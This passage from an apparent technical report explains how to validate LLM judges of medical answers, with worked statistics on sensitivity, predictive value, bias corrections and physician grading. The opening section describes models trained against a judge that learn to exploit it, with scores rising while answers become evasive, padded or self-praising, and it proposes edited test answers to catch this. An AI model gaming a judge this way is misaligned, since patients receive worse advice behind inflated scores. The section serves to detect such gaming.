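A benchmark for testing judges should include answers from models that have trained against a judge. Med-RewardBench's answers come from ordinary models, so they may include few that exploit a judge's weaknesses. The answers should come from several points in training, because different kinds of damage can appear at very different times. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its models to track the decline and found that appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, while self-praise took more than 400 steps to appear. Ideally, testers would also train a small model against each judge, because a model learns to exploit the particular errors of the judge it trains against.

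The benchmark should also include padded and evasive answers, which designers can make by editing good ones:

| Edit to a good answer about the young man's X-ray | What the judge's score should do |
|---|---|
| Rephrase it | Stay the same |
| Add ten true but irrelevant facts | Stay the same or fall |
| Move "do not send home" to the end of a long answer | Fall |
| Replace the diagnosis with a list of every cause of chest pain | Fall sharply |
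| Replace the plan with "consult a healthcare professional" | Fall sharply |

Physicians would need to check that the edits have the intended effect, because a longer list of possible causes sometimes makes a better clinical answer. Score changes should also be clearly larger than those caused by rephrasing.

Physicians and the judge should grade answers from the same points in the model's training, and the physicians shouldn't know which point each answer came from. Plotting the two sets of scores together would show how far into training the judge can be trusted. If both rise until step 200 and only the judge's rise after that, the developer should keep the model from step 200. A second judge might match physicians less often on the untrained model's answers but keep agreeing with them until step 400. That judge would score lower on a fixed test but could still be the better one to train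 with.

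## How much physician grading does it take to validate a judge?

The amount of physician grading needed depends mostly on how rare the important errors are. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 AI answers to patients' questions, and 4% of them are dangerous. A judge flags 80% of the dangerous answers and 5% of the rest.

| Invented example | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 480 | 800 |
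| Not flagged | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 9,440 answers, so its accuracy is 94.4%. A judge that never flagged anything would be right 96% of the time and would let all 400 dangerous answers through. Three other figures are more useful:

- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous answers that the judge flags: 320/400, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of the other answers that it leaves unflagged: 9,120/9,600, or 95%.
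- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that are dangerous: 320/800, or 40%.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the errors are, as with GPT-5.4's warnings about faulty reasoning steps. If 20% of the answers were dangerous instead of 4%, 80% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

The 80 missed answers are hard to find because they make up fewer than one in 100 unflagged answers. A physician who spot-checked 100 unflagged answers would have a 42% chance of finding none of them.

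### Recovering the true rate of dangerous answers

The judge flags 8% of the answers, twice the true rate. If the hospital knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 0.04. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI judges. The correction estimates the share of answers that are dangerous but doesn't identify which ones they are.

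The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate everywhere. Suppose 4% of dermatology answers are dangerous too, but the judge's specificity there is 98%. The judge would flag 5.1% of all dermatology answers, and the formula, using the overall specificity of 95%, would estimate that only 0.2% are dangerous instead of 4%.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a second model gives dangerous answers only 3% of the time, but writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity to 92%. The judge would flag 10.2% of its answers, and the formula would put its true rate at 6.9%, so the safer model would look much more dangerous than the first.

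Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind, though not in medicine. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

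The correction made things worse because its formula divides by Youden's J, which runs from 0 for a judge that flags at random to 1 for a perfect one. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. The hospital's judge has a J of 0.75, while Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its interval, and the difference in J between the models. However, a small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied and the values of J looked acceptable, the shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind.

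A small sample can make the corrected rate unreliable even when the judge's error rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. It estimated the judge's error rates from 164 pairs and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. In the small set, the judge wrongly called 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs similar. If it had called 8% of the large set similar, the corrected rate would be 5.7%. With two more of these errors in the small set, the corrected rate would be 3.3%.

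### From 246 dangerous answers to 6,150 random ones

To estimate a percentage p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or 246. But only dangerous answers count towards sensitivity. At a rate of 4%, physicians would have to grade about 246/0.04 = 6,150 randomly drawn answers to find that many.

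In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna and colleagues had six physicians grade answers to patients' questions. Grading a whole answer took an average of 239 seconds, so one physician would need about 410 hours to grade 6,150 answers. At the study's pay of $25 an hour, that would cost about $10,200, or three times as much with three physicians per answer. The answers were short, averaging under 200 tokens.

Many validations are far smaller. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians scored 150 model-written clinical notes from each of two datasets. On one dataset, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.66 to 0.86. This is reasonable evidence that the judge can compare the general quality of notes. But if 4% of the notes were dangerous, a sample of 150 would include about six. A judge that caught five of the six could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

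Measuring positive predictive value takes much less grading, because physicians need to read only flagged answers. Grading about 369 of them would estimate the hospital's 40% to within 5 percentage points. A study that graded only flagged answers would show how many false alarms to expect, but not how many dangerous answers the judge missed.

### Enriched samples and their weights

An enriched sample contains a higher proportion of dangerous answers than a random one. The obvious way to build one is to oversample the answers the judge flagged. Suppose physicians grade all 800 flagged answers and a random tenth of the rest. They find 320 dangerous answers among the flagged ones and about 8 among the 920 unflagged answers they grade. The raw counts give a sensitivity of 320/328, or 98%. This is far too high because the 8 represent about 80 dangerous answers among all the unflagged ones, so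 the estimate should be about 320/400, or 80%.

To correct this, the hospital weights each answer by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Each unflagged answer in the sample stands for ten, so the 8 misses represent 80. The sensitivity is therefore 320/(320 + 80), or 80%.

Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the sample had included 4 misses, the estimate would be 89%, and with 12 it would be 73%. To narrow that range, physicians must grade many more unflagged answers, so enriching the sample with answers the judge flagged saves almost no work in measuring sensitivity.

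A better signal would also pick out the answers the judge misses. The hospital could oversample questions about emergencies and drug doses, or answers that an unrelated judge flagged. Suppose such a signal puts 90% of the dangerous answers in one fifth of the pool, and the judge is equally sensitive in that fifth and in the rest. Then about 3,100 gradings (1,850 from that fifth and 1,250 from the rest) would be as informative as 6,150 random ones. Planting errors in good answers would reduce the number to 246, but would measure only how well the judge finds planted errors.

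If the designers of an enriched set chose answers because they were dangerous, the Rogan-Gladen formula can use the judge's error rates from that set without further adjustment, because it treats dangerous and safe answers separately. Lee and colleagues show that the correction then stays unbiased, provided the judge's error rates are the same in the enriched set and the set being evaluated. Choosing answers by the judge's flags breaks that condition, and the 98% figure is an example.

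### Many judge scores and a few physician scores

A hospital may mainly want to know how often its model gives dangerous answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of trusted labels. For a rate, the estimate is

judge's rate on all answers + (physicians' rate − judge's rate on the graded answers)

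The part in brackets measures how far off the judge is. Suppose physicians grade 1,000 random answers and find 5% dangerous, while the judge flags 9% of the same answers and 8% of the full pool. The estimate is 8% + (5% − 9%), or 4%. It is lower than the physicians' 5% because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full pool, which shows that the sample contained too many dangerous answers. The method requires no assumptions about how the judge makes errors.

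This estimate requires a random sample or proper weights. If the hospital had enriched the sample so that half of the graded answers were dangerous, the judge would flag 42.5% of all graded answers, and the unweighted estimate would be 8% + (50% − 42.5%), or 15.5%.

The method can also do worse than ignoring the judge. With 1,000 random physician grades and an unlimited supply of judge scores, the published formulas give these margins for the hospital's estimate of 4%:

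| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Physicians' grades alone | ±1.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.0 points |

The judge's 480 false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested seven judges on general chat. For every judge, using the human labels alone would have been more precise than using them for the Rogan-Gladen correction. On an easier benchmark, the correction was more precise for GPT-4.1-mini. The correction is more useful when a hospital already has the judge's error rates from an earlier study and wants to estimate the danger rate in a new batch without new grading, but that is also when the error rates are most likely to have changed.

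*PPI++* (2023) solves the noise problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

physicians' rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the graded answers)

The judge has no influence when λ is 0, and the method is the same as the original when λ is 1. The best value for the hospital's judge is about 0.39, which would change the 5% in the example to 4.6%. On Fiedler's biology questions, this method put the right model ahead but overstated its 4.8-point lead as 13 to 15 points. It needed human labels for both models.

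Chen, Guo and Li (2026) found in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that this method reduces the physician grading needed by roughly R², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the physicians'. The hospital's judge has an R² of 0.29, so about 710 physician grades would be enough instead of 1,000. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would reduce the grading by about 70%.

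Clinical examples are still scarce. Chen and colleagues apply their formulas to blood pressure measurements and images of skin lesions, but not to judges of medical answers. The method also estimates only how often the solver gives dangerous answers. A hospital that wants to use the judge to catch individual dangerous answers still has to measure the judge's sensitivity.

### What the physicians should grade

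Physicians in *CQA-EVAL* agreed more on correctness when they graded sentence by sentence, but more on relevance when they graded whole answers. *CQA-EVAL* therefore recommends choosing the method to suit the quality being graded. Three physicians graded each answer, using a detailed guide with examples. The answers were to 100 questions from users of a health app and came from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

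The grading method also changed the scores. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when graders read them whole, but 0.99 when graders read them sentence by sentence. GPT-4's answers scored 0.92 whole and 0.98 sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest that graders marked the physicians' answers down for being short, and that reading one sentence at a time prevented this.

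Grading six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, nearly twice as long as grading the whole answer. Grading three took about as long as grading the whole answer, and the ratings were similar to those from all six (a correlation above 0.8). Three sentences are therefore an efficient sample for estimating average correctness, but a poor one for finding rare dangers. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random three will miss it 62.5% of the time. Grading sentences also doesn't catch warnings that the answer leaves out, so the team suggests trying checklists of risks.

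The agreement on correctness, about 0.9, also deserves some caution. The study used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories, however common each category is. A value near 0.9 corresponds to about 94% raw agreement. But the correctness ratings averaged about 0.97. If 97% of the verdicts were "correct", two physicians who assigned verdicts at random at that rate would agree about 94% of the time. The high kappa may therefore reflect how many sentences were right rather than agreement between physicians about which ones were wrong.

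Sentence-by-sentence instructions helped GPT-4o, the study's judge, less consistently than they helped the physicians. They improved its agreement with the physicians on correctness when answers were scored on a three-point scale, but reduced it when a single wrong sentence made the whole answer count as wrong. Bologna and colleagues recommend using such a judge to supplement physicians rather than replace them.

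Physicians' mistakes also distort the measurement more when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose a physician recognises all 400 dangerous answers in the hospital's pool, but also marks 2% of the safe ones, or 192 answers, as dangerous. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the physician's, it will flag only about 10 of those 192, and its measured sensitivity will fall from 80% to 56%. A second physician could correct most of the false labels by rereading the 592 answers that the first one marked as dangerous.

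### A procedure for a new clinical task

1. Define "dangerous" in writing with physicians from the relevant specialty, and decide what the judge's verdict will be used for. A judge that triggers a physician's review can tolerate more false alarms than one that blocks answers automatically.
2. Have two or more physicians independently grade a few hundred random answers, with a separate grade for each criterion. This pilot shows whether they share a standard and roughly how rare dangerous answers are, which determines the sample size.
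3. Finish adjusting the judge before the main test, and keep all answers about the same case on one side of the split. Even a few cases can change a judge, as PrecepTron's training on 2 to 46 cases per task showed, so reusing them would inflate the result.
4. Draw the test answers from the models and patients that the judge will face, and record each answer's chance of selection. Oversample risky questions, but include plenty of unflagged answers, because the judge's misses are among them.
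5. Hide the judge's verdict and the name of the solver from the physicians, so that neither can sway their grades. Have a second physician reread every answer marked dangerous and a random sample of the others, since a few wrong labels can distort the sensitivity.
6. Report weighted sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, for each solver and specialty, and the positive predictive value at the danger rate expected in use. Overall figures can hide a specialty where the judge misses most of the danger. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* also asks researchers to report whether their conclusions would change with a different judge.
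7. Grade a fresh random sample whenever the solver, the judge or the mix of patients changes, because the old error rates may no longer apply. PPI++ can reduce the number of grades needed to update the danger rate, but a new estimate of sensitivity again requires enough dangerous answers.
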